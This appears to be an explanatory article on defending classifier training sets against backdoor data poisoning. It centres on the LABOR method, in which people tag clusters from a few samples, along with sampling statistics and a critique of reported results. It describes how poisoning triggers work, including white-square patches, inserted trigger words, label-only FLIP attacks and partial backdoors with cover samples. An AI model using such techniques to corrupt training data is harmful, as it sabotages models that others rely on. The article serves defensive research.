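# Finding poisoned training data by having people label a few samples per cluster

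## Poisoned training sets and the limits of random inspection

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through the data it learns from. The best-studied targets are classifiers, models that sort inputs such as photographs, sound clips or customer complaints into a fixed list of classes. A classifier learns from a training set, a large collection of items, each labelled with its class. The data curator, the person or team that assembles and checks this set, rarely produces all of it. Much of the data comes from crowd workers, labelling firms, websites and devices, and poisoned items can enter through any of these sources and train the model to behave in ways its owner does not want.

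Backdoor poisoning trains a model to make an error chosen by the attacker when a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. Otherwise the model works normally. In an early example, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier of US road signs to read a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign had a special sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note. The classifier lost less than 1% in accuracy on ordinary signs. In their scenario the attacker ran the training. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, showed that an attacker who only contributes data can also implant a backdoor.

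### An example with a white square

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Just a little human intelligence feedback!*, ran an attack on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They stamped a white square in the lower right corner of 500 training images (1%) and changed the labels of those images to "airplane". Then they trained a standard image classifier on the whole training set in the usual way.

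The model is trained on hundreds of images of frogs, trucks and dogs labeled "airplane". Nothing about a frog explains that label, but every one of these images has a white square in the corner, so the model learns to associate the square with "airplane". After training, it classifies a photograph of a horse as a horse, but classifies the same photograph with the square added as an airplane.

The 500 altered images are the poisoned samples, "airplane" is the target label, and the 1% is the poisoning rate. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs with the trigger that the model assigns to the target label. Researchers usually exclude inputs that already belong to the target class, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021)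 does in its definition. In the white-square experiment, the attack success rate was 99.67%. Clean accuracy was 93.01%, against 93.57% for the same kind of model trained on untouched data. A curator who tested the finished model on ordinary photographs would have no reason to worry about a gap of half a point.

### Kinds of poisoning and kinds of backdoor

The white-square attack is dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker changes a sample's label to the target label, so the label no longer matches the content. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters only the content and the label stays correct. In this example, the attacker would add the white square to images that really show airplanes. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives malware detection as a setting where clean-label poisoning arises naturally, because attackers can submit files but antivirus tools assign the labels.

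Clean-label attacks are harder to carry out, and NIST notes that they typically need more poisoned samples. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, tried the simplest version, adding a small corner pattern to correctly labelled images and changing nothing else. Even at 25% poisoning, the attack passed 50% success for only one class. A model that can recognise an airplane by its wings doesn't need the corner pattern to classify it. They got the attack to work by first distorting the images slightly, which made them harder to classify and led the model to rely on the pattern.

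This is the most important distinction for the curator, because a check that compares labels with content can only catch dirty-label attacks. Such a check can, however, catch attacks that leave no visible trace in the images. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) study an attack called FLIP that changes only labels, so no training image contains the trigger. Flipping 1,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, most of them to the target label, made a model assign 99.7% of triggered images from one class to the attacker's target class. Someone who searched the training images for tampering would find nothing, because the wrong labels are the only evidence.

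Backdoors also differ in which inputs they work on. A universal (or source-agnostic) backdoor, like the one with the white square, works on inputs of any class. A partial (or source-specific) backdoor works only on inputs of a chosen source class. To build a partial backdoor, the attacker mislabels triggered images from the source class and adds "cover samples", which are triggered images from other classes with their correct labels. The model then learns to respond to the trigger only in images from the source class. Luo and colleagues made a partial backdoor that caused a model to classify automobiles as airplanes. It worked on 97.75% of automobiles with the square, but on only 2.3% of triggered images from the other classes.

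Partial backdoors are a problem for detectors that examine a trained model's internal representations. With a universal backdoor, the representations of poisoned images tend to be separate from those of real members of the target class. *Demon in the Variant* (2019) found in its experiments that the two overlapped when the backdoor was partial. But the mislabelled automobiles are still pictures of automobiles, so comparing images with their labels can help find them.

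### What the curator has to work with

Luo and colleagues assume that the attacker supplies part of the data but has no control over what happens next. The curator has full access to every item and label and also controls the training, so the curator can train a model just to study the data. However, the curator has no subset of the data that is certain to be clean and does not know the trigger or the type of backdoor. Dey and Islam assume that the curator knows similarly little and has also seen no sign of an attack.

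Many detection methods require a little more than this. In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) also assume that the curator doesn't know the trigger, the poisoning rate or the target label, but they require a small reference set of trusted items, by default 30 per class, or 300 images for CIFAR-10. Someone has to verify that those items are clean. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAGE* that careful checking takes the same effort for each item, so the total effort grows in proportion to the size of the set. They also warn that mistakes can do serious harm, citing earlier tests in which one poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made a detector perform worse than chance.

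### Why looking at random items fails

The obvious way to use human effort is to pick items at random and look at them. Suppose that the poisoning rate is ε and that a reviewer recognises every poisoned sample on sight. Each draw misses the poison with probability 1 − ε, and n draws all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^n. The chance of finding at least one poisoned sample is therefore

1 − (1 − ε)^n.

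For a 95% chance, (1 − ε)^n must fall to 0.05 or below, so n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε). At a poisoning rate of 1% this comes to 299 draws. At 0.1% it comes to 2,995. A handy approximation is three divided by the poisoning rate. (The formula treats draws as independent. A reviewer who never looks at the same item twice needs slightly fewer, about 2,900 instead of 2,995 in a set of 50,000.)

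Poisoning rates can realistically be well below 1%. Chen and colleagues needed only about 50 poisoned images among some 600,000 for an attack success rate above 90%, and at that rate the formula gives roughly 36,000 draws. Reviewers who miss some poisoned samples need even more draws. Someone who recognises half of them needs 598 draws at a 1% rate, and people can recognise far fewer than half when the triggers are subtle.

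If a perfect reviewer inspects 299 random items and finds no poison, the curator can say with 95% confidence that the poisoning rate is below 1%. This does not make the data safe, because a backdoor may need a poisoning rate far below 1%.

The larger problem is that removing poison takes far more inspection than detecting it. In those 299 draws, the curator would find about three poisoned samples on average. That leaves about 497 of the 500 in the white-square example, easily enough for the backdoor to survive. Random inspection finds poison in proportion to how much of the data is inspected, so to remove 95% of it, the curator would have to inspect about 47,500 of the 50,000 images.

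If the trigger is a visible patch in a fixed place, such as a white square, a reviewer needs to notice it only once, because a program can then search for all the other images that contain it. This does not work for triggers that consist of a faint distortion or of noise that differs from image to image, or for FLIP, where the images contain no trigger.

A more promising version of the objection is that a curator can sometimes use a few known poisoned samples to find the rest by similarity. Han and colleagues gave their method two confirmed poisoned images and 20 confirmed clean ones from CIFAR-10, and it flagged every other image that resembled the poisoned pair more than the clean examples. On average, it recovered at least 480 of 500 poisoned samples. But those were clean-label attacks without a trigger, each meant to make the model misclassify one particular test image. Against four clean-label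 backdoors, the same method left attack success rates of between 13% and 46%. The curator also has to find the first two poisoned samples, and if 1% of the data is poisoned, it takes 473 random draws to have a 95% chance of drawing at least two.

Choosing which samples to inspect helps more than inspecting a larger random sample. Tsipras and colleagues poisoned 100 of 50,000 images with an ordinary dirty-label attack, trained a simple classifier on 1,024 clean examples, and used it to rank the training set by how badly each label fitted its image. The 300 worst fits included about 20 poisoned images, while a random 300 would contain fewer than one on average. Disagreement between label and content is evidently a strong signal. But the ranking depended on the 1,024 clean examples, and the curator has none.

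### Grouping the data first

Clustering sorts items into groups, or clusters, by similarity alone, so a curator can judge content without trusting any labels. A program first turns each item into a list of numbers that describes its content, so that similar items get similar lists. A common algorithm, k-means, then picks a starting centre for each cluster, assigns every item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its items, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. The curator knows how many classes the data should have and can request that many clusters.

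The clustering doesn't use labels, so an attacker can't influence it by pairing a trigger with a wrong label, which is how a backdoor works. A picture of a frog with a white square in the corner still looks mostly like a frog, so it will usually be grouped with the other frogs.

The grouping is not always right, and two measures describe how good it is. The toy example below has 300 images, 100 each of airplanes, ships and birds, which an algorithm has sorted into three clusters. The columns give the number of images of each kind, based on what they actually show rather than how they are labeled.

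| Cluster | Airplanes | Ships | Birds | Total | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 8 | 12 | 110 | 82% |
| B | 6 | 88 | 6 | 100 | 88% |
| C | 4 | 4 | 82 | 90 | 91% |

Cluster purity is the share of a cluster's members that belong to its most common true class. For cluster A that is 90 out of 110, or 82%. Clustering accuracy is the share of all items that are in the cluster matched to their true class, with each cluster matched to a different class so that this share is as large as possible. Here the best matching is A with airplanes, B with ships and C with birds, so the accuracy is (90 + 88 + 82) / 300, or 87%.

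Clusters can be pure even when clustering accuracy is low. Suppose the algorithm had split the ships into two clusters of 50 and put all the airplanes and birds in the third. Both ship clusters would be perfectly pure, but only one could be matched to the ship class. The other would have to be matched to a class it does not contain, and clustering accuracy would drop to 50%.

Calculating either measure exactly requires the true classes, which a curator with suspect data does not have, but the supplied labels give a close estimate when poison is rare. If 1% of the labels are wrong, clustering accuracy computed from them is off by at most one percentage point.

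Now suppose that three of the 88 ships in cluster B are poisoned with a white square in the corner and the label "airplane". A reviewer looks at a handful of images from the cluster, sees mostly ships, and names it "ship". The reviewer does not have to spot a trigger or know what a backdoor is. A program then lists every image in the cluster that is not labeled "ship", including the three poisoned images, which nobody may have looked at. Luo and colleagues built their method, LABOR, on this kind of comparison, and they say a person needs to look at fewer than 20 images per cluster. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, that is under 200 images, fewer than random inspection needs for a good chance of finding a single poisoned one. The list for cluster B also includes the six airplanes and six birds that ended up in the cluster, even though their labels are correct.

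## The procedure from clusters to a list of suspects

LABOR takes a training set that may contain poison and returns it without the items it has flagged. Luo and colleagues divide the work into four steps, only one of which needs a person. Two images from the white-square attack can illustrate the steps. The poisoned frog is a photograph of a frog with a white square in the corner and the label "airplane". The clean frog has no square and is labeled "frog".

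### The four steps

The curator first trains an ordinary classifier on the whole suspect set, using the supplied labels. If the set contains poison, this classifier will probably have a backdoor. That does no harm, because nobody will deploy it and the curator only wants its prediction for each training item. The classifier predicts "airplane" for the poisoned frog and "frog" for the clean one.

Next, a clustering algorithm takes the same images without their labels and sorts them into as many numbered clusters as there are classes, which is ten for CIFAR-10. The two frog images look similar, so they will probably end up in the same cluster, say number 7, although nobody knows yet what that cluster contains.

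A person then looks at a few random images from each cluster and tags the cluster with the class that most of them belong to. Luo and colleagues suggest 5 to 10 images for small or uniform clusters and 15 to 20 for large or varied ones. Cluster 7 gets the tag "frog", which applies to every image in it, including the two frogs, which the reviewer has probably never seen.

Finally, a program compares the classifier's prediction for each item with the tag of the item's cluster. The clean frog has "frog" for both and stays in the training set. The poisoned frog has the prediction "airplane" and the tag "frog", so it goes on the list of suspects. The curator deletes all the suspects and trains a new model from scratch on the rest. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* that a curator can clean the data with a small network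 and then train a larger one of a different design on the result.

The list of suspects depends on the clustering. If the algorithm puts the clean frog among the birds, the program flags it by mistake. If it puts the poisoned frog among the airplanes, the prediction matches its tag, and the frog stays in the training data.

The program compares the tag with the classifier's prediction, not with the supplied label. For most training items this makes no difference, because a trained network usually reproduces the labels it was trained on. But if the classifier has not fully learned the backdoor, it may predict "frog" for a poisoned image of a frog. The prediction then matches the tag, and the image stays in the set with its false label. Comparing the tag with the supplied label would catch this image, and would also make the first step unnecessary. The difference could matter for an attack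 like FLIP, which puts no trigger in the training images, so the classifier can reproduce a false label only by memorising the individual image. Luo and colleagues tested only the version that uses predictions, and they did not test FLIP.

### Why the clusters should expose the poison

Luo and colleagues expect poisoned images to cluster with their true class, because the algorithm isn't given the false labels and the trigger rarely hides the main object. Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) found independent evidence for this in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*. They trained networks on poisoned CIFAR-10 images with and without the labels, then plotted how the networks represented the images. The poisoned images formed their own group in the networks trained with labels, but lay close to clean images of their true class in those trained without. Huang and colleagues give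 another reason for this: label-free training alters the images heavily at random, which damages the trigger and makes it hard to learn.

An attacker who expected such a defence could try to design a trigger so distinctive that the poisoned images cluster together even without labels. Huang and colleagues simulated an attacker who had the entire clean dataset and could spread the trigger over the whole image. The attack had a success rate of 99.70% against an undefended model and 1.02% against their defence, which begins with label-free training. They think the trigger failed because the attacker had tuned it to one trained network and the defender's network was different. The result is encouraging for LABOR but doesn't test it, because the later stages of their defence may have helped.

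None of the four steps refers to the trigger, so the trigger's design should matter little as long as the object stays recognisable. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) introduced a trigger that bends the whole image slightly, in a way that is hard to see, instead of adding a pattern. A frog image bent this way still belongs with the other frog images. The same should hold for ISSBA, which adds faint noise that differs for every image.

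The type of backdoor should not matter much either. The partial backdoor's mislabelled automobiles cluster with other automobiles, so the program flags them. The cover samples have predictions that match their tags, so they stay in the training set, where they help the new model learn that a white square does not mean "airplane".

LABOR can't detect clean-label attacks, so Luo and colleagues recommend running an automated detector alongside it. Han and colleagues' method could also be used for these attacks if the curator can find a few poisoned samples to start with.

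### What the experiments found

In each experiment, Luo and colleagues poisoned a dataset, trained a model on it, and measured the model's clean accuracy and attack success rate. Then they applied LABOR, trained a new model on the remaining data, and measured both again.

Three image tests, on CIFAR-10, MNIST and COVID_CT, used the white square to plant a universal backdoor. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 1% of the training images got the square and the label "0". In COVID_CT, a small set of CT scans, ten scans of patients without COVID-19 got the square and a positive label.

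For speech, the trigger was a background noise in 1,000 of 11,360 recordings of spoken digits. For text, it was a set of words, such as "jerky" and "tents", inserted into 250 of 25,000 film reviews from IMDB. The attacker also inserted a similar set of words into 3,000 of about 100,000 consumer complaints about financial services. The network-traffic test used CIC-IDS2017, a dataset for training intrusion detectors. The attacker relabelled as harmless 21,630 attack records that had low values on three measurements, including average packet size.

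The remaining tests varied the trigger or the backdoor. The partial backdoor used 250 mislabelled automobiles and 250 cover samples. WaNet and ISSBA both had a poisoning rate of 10%. The ISSBA test used 100,000 images from 200 classes of ImageNet, a large photo collection. In the all-to-all attack, also at 10%, the attacker changes each poisoned image's label to the next class in the list, so airplanes are labelled as automobiles and automobiles as birds.

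| Test | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, white square | 99.67% | 11.70% | 93.01% | 92.70% |
| MNIST, white square | 99.96% | 10.27% | 99.78% | 99.10% |
| COVID_CT, white square | 87.63% | 9.71% | 91.20% | 89.57% |
| Spoken digits, noise | 99.16% | 10.35% | 86.43% | 86.27% |
| Consumer complaints, words | 99.59% | 14.83% | 79.57% | 79.30% |
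| IMDB reviews, words | 92.59% | 7.83% | 90.26% | 88.57% |
| Network traffic, low values | 85.64% | 6.14% | 95.36% | 94.96% |
| CIFAR-10, partial backdoor | 97.75% | 12.24% | 93.32% | 90.88% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 99.32% | 10.13% | 93.98% | 93.07% |
| ImageNet-200, ISSBA | 93.27% | 12.35% | 85.07% | 83.69% |
| CIFAR-10, all-to-all | 61.84% | 9.61% | 93.87% | 93.28% |

Luo and colleagues also planted several triggers at once in CIFAR-10, each at a poisoning rate of 1%. In one test, black, white and grey patches led to three different target labels. In another, black squares in the four corners all led to "airplane". Every trigger had a success rate above 99% before cleansing and at most 11.70% afterwards. When they raised the poisoning rate of the ordinary white-square attack to 3%, 5% and 7%, attack success still fell to about 10%.

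The drop is large in every test, across images, sound, text and network records. Clean accuracy fell by less than two points in every test except the partial-backdoor test, where the new model lost 2.4 points. These losses are small considering that LABOR also deletes thousands of clean images.

Two of the tests are weaker evidence than they seem. Luo and colleagues repeated the partial-backdoor test with an older network design, VGG16, and attack success fell to 7.81%. But they give two different clean accuracies for the model before cleansing, 95.54% and 89.71%. Accuracy afterwards was 88.71%, so cleansing lowered it by either about seven points or one. The lower starting figure is easier to believe, because *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, reports 92.09% for a closely related network trained on clean CIFAR-10 data.

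The all-to-all attack was also weak to begin with, with a success rate of 61.84%. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the backdoor's dependence on the class of the image. Yet Nguyen and Tran reached 93.36% on the same dataset with an all-to-all version of WaNet, although their attacker controlled the training as well as the data. A defence that works against the weaker attack may do less well against the stronger one.

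### How much of the backdoor is left

After cleansing, most of the attack success rates are around 10%, which Luo and colleagues describe as close to random guessing. Random guessing is the wrong baseline for judging whether the backdoor is gone. A model that guessed among ten classes would pick "airplane" 10% of the time, but the new CIFAR-10 model classifies 92.70% of ordinary images correctly, and without a backdoor it should classify a frog with a white square as a frog.

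A clean model assigns a triggered frog to "airplane" only when it makes an ordinary mistake and the mistake happens to be "airplane". Let a be the model's clean accuracy and K the number of classes. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong classes, the expected attack success rate is

(1 − a) / (K − 1).

For the CIFAR-10 model this is 0.073 / 9, or about 0.8%. Qi and colleagues measured similar attack success rates, between 0.6% and 0.8%, in new models after cleansing CIFAR-10 of a patch attack with eight different detectors.

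The 10% makes sense if the test images included airplanes. A good model labels an airplane correctly with or without a white square, and including airplanes in the count would score those correct labels as successes for the attacker. With K classes of equal size and accuracy a, the airplanes contribute a / K to the rate and mistakes on the other classes contribute (1 − a) / K. The sum is 1 / K for any accuracy, or 10% for ten classes.

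Including the target class would depart from the usual definition. Luo and colleagues' definition should also exclude it, because they define success as a triggered input that the model *misclassifies* into the target label. But their results for MNIST, spoken digits and WaNet are all within half a point of 10%, which would be a strange coincidence if the target class were excluded.

The two-class datasets don't fit this explanation. The table compares six of the reported rates with those expected from a clean model under each way of counting, assuming equally sized classes and evenly spread mistakes.

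| Test | Classes | Reported after cleansing | Clean model, target class excluded | Clean model, target class included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, white square | 10 | 11.70% | 0.8% | 10% |
| MNIST, white square | 10 | 10.27% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Spoken digits, noise | 10 | 10.35% | 1.5% | 10% |
| COVID_CT, white square | 2 | 9.71% | 10.4% | 50% |
| IMDB reviews, words | 2 | 7.83% | 11.4% | 50% |
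| ImageNet-200, ISSBA | 200 | 12.35% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

For the two-class datasets, COVID_CT and IMDB, including the target class would put the rate near 50%. The reported rates are far lower, about what one would expect from the ordinary mistakes of a model with no backdoor. These results suggest that Luo and colleagues excluded the target class and removed the backdoor completely, but the ten-class results look harmless only if they included the target class.

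For the white-square attack on CIFAR-10, if the test included airplanes, the model assigned only 2% to 3% of the other triggered images to "airplane", so little of the backdoor was left. If the test excluded airplanes, the backdoor still worked on more than 10% of the images. Test results broken down by true class would show which is the case, but Luo and colleagues offer their data only on request.

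In three tests, the backdoor seems to have survived, though it was much weaker. Neither way of counting can explain the success rates that remained after cleansing. With ISSBA, a clean model should score below 1% either way, but the cleansed model scored 12.35%. The partial backdoor's success rate is measured on automobiles with a white square, so it includes no real airplanes, yet the cleansed model classified 12.24% of these automobiles as airplanes. In the all-to-all attack, the target label always differs from the true class, so a clean model should score about 0.7%, but the cleansed model scored 9.61%. In that test, LABOR deleted 4,732 images from a set with 5,000 poisoned ones, so at least 268 poisoned images stayed in.

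### The comparison with other defences

Luo and colleagues compared LABOR with only two other defences, Neural Cleanse and STRIP, and only on WaNet. Attack success fell from 99.32% to 88.73% with Neural Cleanse, to 83.67% with STRIP, and to 10.13% with LABOR.

The two rival methods, Neural Cleanse and STRIP, were designed for tasks other than sorting training data. Neural Cleanse examines a finished model. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign any image to that class, and an unusually small patch suggests a backdoor. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) checks the inputs to a model already in use. It blends each incoming image with several others and checks whether the prediction changes. The prediction usually changes for a clean image, but an image with a strong trigger keeps getting the target label. Unlike LABOR, both methods also need some clean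 data.

*BackdoorBench* lists a version of STRIP adapted to screen a training set. But WaNet was a poor choice of attack for this comparison, which only confirmed what Nguyen and Tran had already reported in 2021, that WaNet gets past both STRIP and Neural Cleanse. WaNet warps images instead of adding a patch, so Neural Cleanse has no patch to find. STRIP blends in other images, which disrupts the warp it would need to detect.

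Methods that do sort training data perform much better on WaNet. Qi and colleagues tested four that look for poisoned samples in the backdoored model's internal representations, and these reduced the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 to between 1.1% and 3.6%. In the same experiments, the rate was 81.8% with STRIP and 90.8% with Neural Cleanse, close to what Luo and colleagues found. Even if LABOR's 10.13% consists mostly of airplanes, LABOR at best matches the four methods on this attack.

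The defence by Huang and colleagues is even more closely related, since it relies on the same property of label-free training. It learns to represent the images without labels, trains a simple classifier on top, and ignores the labels of the half of the data that fits worst. With no human help and no clean data, it reduced the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 to 0.96% for a patch attack and 0.39% for WaNet. Luo and colleagues cite this work but do not compare LABOR with it. They object that such defences produce a safe model rather than a clean dataset, which doesn't suit a curator who wants to use the data for several models. That is a fair reason to want a different method, but comparing the resulting models would still have been informative.

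The choice of attacks also favours LABOR somewhat. Most of its image tests use a visible patch, and *BackdoorBench* found that most defences remove such backdoors easily. It also found that Blended, an attack that overlays a faint second picture on the whole image, was still hard for most of them. LABOR should in principle handle Blended, because the original object remains visible, but Luo and colleagues did not test it.

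The evidence for LABOR is stronger on partial backdoors. When Qi and colleagues tested one on CIFAR-10, three of the four methods that had worked against WaNet left attack success rates of 98% or more. The fourth, SPECTRE, left a rate of 1.0%, but Luo and colleagues note that it needs clean samples and an estimate of the poisoning rate. LABOR needs neither, and it reduced the success rate of a similar attack to 12.24%.

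## How many samples to inspect in each cluster

If a reviewer looks at one random image and labels the whole cluster after it, the chance that the label is right equals the share of images in the cluster's majority class. Cluster B in the toy example is 88% ships, so inspecting one image gives the right label 88% of the time. Dimitriadou, Manghwani and Hoad use this one-sample method in *ClusterClean* on messages from Amazon customers to sellers. Their program groups the messages, and a person labels one message from each cluster with no labeled messages. The program then applies that label to the whole cluster. *ClusterClean* leaves open whether people should inspect more than one sample in larger or more varied clusters.

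In LABOR, the reviewer looks at several images and assigns the tag that fits most of them, which makes the tag more reliable. Luo and colleagues give a formula for the increase in reliability.

### The majority formula

Suppose that a share p of the images in a cluster belongs to its most common class, say frogs, and that the reviewer draws n images at random. The chance that exactly k of them are frogs is

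C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of n. This treats the draws as independent, which is accurate enough for clusters of thousands of images. The reviewer tags the cluster "frog" if more than half of the drawn images are frogs. The smallest number that is more than half of n is (n + 1)/2, rounded up if necessary, or ⌈(n + 1)/2⌉. The tagging accuracy is therefore

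the sum of C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k) over all k from ⌈(n + 1)/2⌉ to n.

If a cluster has a purity of 80% and the reviewer looks at five images, the tag is right when at least three of them are frogs. The chance of three frogs is 20.5%, of four 41.0% and of five 32.8%, so the tag is right 94.2% of the time (the rounded figures add up to 94.3%). The table gives the result for other purities and numbers of images.

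| Purity | 5 images | 9 images | 10 images | 15 images | 20 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.1% | 99.9% | 99.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 94.2% | 98.0% | 96.7% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| 70% | 83.7% | 90.1% | 85.0% | 95.0% | 95.2% |
| 60% | 68.3% | 73.3% | 63.3% | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| 40% | 31.7% | 26.7% | 16.6% | 21.3% | 12.8% |

Luo and colleagues use a purity of 80% as their example for CIFAR-10 and conclude that 15 images are enough, because the tag is then right 99.6% of the time. That is correct for 80%, but at 60% purity a tag based on 15 images is wrong more than one time in five.

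Inspecting ten images gives lower accuracy than inspecting nine in every row, because the formula counts a tie as a failure. If five of the first nine images are frogs and the tenth is not, the count is tied and the majority is lost. If only four of the first nine are frogs, a tenth frog produces only a tie. The tenth image can therefore only lower the accuracy. Breaking ties at random, as Dimitriadou and colleagues do when they count known labels, makes the accuracy for ten images exactly equal to that for nine. A reviewer can avoid the problem by drawing an odd number of images, or by drawing one more when there is a tie. The ranges that Luo and colleagues recommend, 5 to 10 and 15 to 20, both end on an even number.

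### Clusters of unequal purity

The p in the formula should be the purity of the cluster being inspected. Luo and colleagues instead use clustering accuracy, a single figure for the whole dataset. This is a cautious estimate of average purity (weighted by cluster size), because clustering accuracy can never be higher than that average. But an average doesn't show which clusters need the most attention.

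Suppose ten clusters of equal size have an average purity of 80%, with eight at 85% and two at 60%, perhaps because the algorithm has trouble separating cats from dogs. If people inspect 15 images from each cluster, the eight purer clusters are almost certain to get the right tag, while each of the two mixed ones has a 78.7% chance. The probability that all ten tags are right is about 62%. If all ten clusters had a purity of 80%, that probability would be 96%.

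The curator needs every tag to be right, so a 99.6% chance of tagging one cluster correctly becomes about a 96% chance (0.996^10) of tagging all ten correctly. With nine images per cluster, that chance falls to 82%, and with five it falls to 55%. Raising it to 99% takes 21 images per cluster, one more than the limit of 20 that Luo and colleagues set.

Tagging every cluster correctly is harder with more classes. In the ImageNet test, Luo and colleagues had 200 clusters and a clustering accuracy of about 70%. If each cluster had that purity, the formula would give a 5% chance of error per cluster when the reviewer inspects 15 images from each, or 3,000 in total. On average, about ten of the 200 tags would be wrong. To have a 95% chance of getting all 200 right, the reviewer would need to inspect about 70 images per cluster, or 14,000 in total. Luo and colleagues do not report how many images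 they inspected in this test or how many tags were wrong.

The curator can catch some wrong tags without inspecting more samples from every cluster. If there are as many clusters as classes and each class dominates one cluster, a single wrong tag must duplicate another cluster's tag and leave one class without a cluster. For example, if two clusters are tagged "cat" and none is tagged "dog", the curator has good reason to inspect both again. This check misses the error if the reviewer swaps the two tags. It can also raise a false alarm, since cats may really be the most common class in both clusters.

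### Majority and plurality

The formula requires more than half of the drawn images to come from one class, but few reviewers would insist on that. Someone who sees seven frogs, three birds, two cats, two deer and a dog will call the cluster "frog", although seven out of 15 is not a majority. This reviewer goes by plurality, choosing the most frequent class whatever its share.

The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if each member of a jury is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the jury grows. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extended the theorem to plurality votes among several options. They proved that the correct option will almost certainly win a large enough vote if each voter is more likely to choose it than any other single option, even if the probability of choosing it is well below one half. Here the drawn images correspond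 to the voters, and the cluster's most common class corresponds to the correct option.

In one of List and Goodin's examples, each vote has a 35% chance of going to the correct option and chances of 20%, 15%, 15% and 15% of going to the four wrong ones. The correct option gets more votes than any other 88.3% of the time with 51 votes and 97.4% of the time with 101. If it needed more than half of the 51 votes, it would win only about 1% of the time.

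The accuracy of the tag therefore depends on how the wrong images are distributed as well as how many there are. If a cluster is 60% frogs and all the other images are birds, 15 draws give the right tag 78.7% of the time, as in the table, because plurality and majority are the same when there are only two classes. If the other 40% is spread evenly over nine classes, each makes up only about 4.4% of the cluster, and 15 draws give the right tag more than 99% of the time.

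Li and Li (2026), in *From Discovery to Decision*, calculated the same effect for a language model that answers a question 16 times. In their example, the model is right 30% of the time, wrong 60% of the time and gives no answer 10% of the time. The right answer wins the vote 7.4% of the time if the wrong answers are all the same, but 88.7% of the time if they are spread evenly over 32 possibilities. Li and Li also proved that merging several wrong answers into one never helps the right answer.

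Luo and colleagues' formula therefore describes the worst case, in which all the wrong images belong to one rival class. In the ImageNet example, the estimate of ten wrong tags is realistic if each class has a single lookalike, but pessimistic if the errors are spread over many of the 200 classes.

The worst case can be very bad when two classes are nearly equal. Let a and b be the shares of the two largest classes in a cluster. Each draw increases the leading class's lead by one with probability a and reduces it by one with probability b. After n draws the lead averages n(a − b), and its standard deviation is the square root of n[(a + b) − (a − b)²]. For a 95% chance that the right class is ahead, the average lead has to be about 1.645 standard deviations, which gives

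n ≈ 2.7 × [(a + b) − (a − b)²] / (a − b)².

For a cluster split 45% to 40%, the formula gives about 900 samples. Halving the gap would roughly quadruple that number. The approximation agrees with exact calculations by List and Goodin. For shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, where the gap is also five points, the formula gives about 800 samples, and List and Goodin found an accuracy of 91.8% with 601 votes and 96.5% with 1,001.

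A strict majority rule can't resolve such a cluster. When the most common class makes up less than half of the cluster, it can reach a majority in the sample only by luck, which becomes less likely as the sample grows. In the 40% row of the table, tagging accuracy falls from 31.7% with five images to 21.3% with 15. Many of these failures would leave the cluster without a tag because no class would have a majority. With a plurality rule, more images always help in the long run, though it may take 900 images.

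Inspecting 900 images to settle a 45% to 40% split is probably not worthwhile. Either tag would be wrong for more than half of the cluster, so the curator gains little by choosing the larger class. Splitting the cluster into purer parts is a better use of the effort.

### When the reviewer misnames images

So far the reviewer has named every image correctly. Now suppose the reviewer gets 5% of them wrong. In a cluster with 80% frogs, the probability that a draw shows a frog and the reviewer recognises it is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. (Other animals that the reviewer mistakes for frogs add about 0.001 to the probability of a "frog" label if the mistakes are evenly spread.) With 15 images, tagging accuracy drops from 99.6% to 98.7%, and the chance that all ten tags are right drops from 96% to 87%.

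A naming error of 5% is realistic for careful reviewers of small photographs, but others do much worse. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) introduced CIFAR-N, which consists of crowd workers' labels for the CIFAR-10 training images. According to *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023), three sets of these labels were 81.9% to 82.8% accurate. With a naming error of 18%, the probability of 0.8 falls to about 0.66, and the formula gives a tagging accuracy of about 90% for 15 images. At that accuracy, the chance of ten correct tags is about one in three.

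The way a curator organises the labelling affects the error rate. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019) collected 511,400 judgements of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, about 51 per image, in a dataset called CIFAR-10H. Participants practised first and had no time limit. Every 20 images they saw an obvious one as an attention check, and the study excluded anyone who scored below 75% on these checks. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* attributes the dataset's low error rate to such controls. A curator who needs a few hundred judgements can easily use the same controls.

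Naming errors are also spread unevenly. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) found that people agreed unanimously on only 35.7% of the CIFAR-10H images. Where they disagreed, the second most popular answer was usually a related animal, such as a horse for a deer or a dog for a cat. Frogs and ships should therefore be easier to tag than the 5% figure suggests, and cats and dogs harder. A clustering algorithm may well confuse the same pairs, since they look alike.

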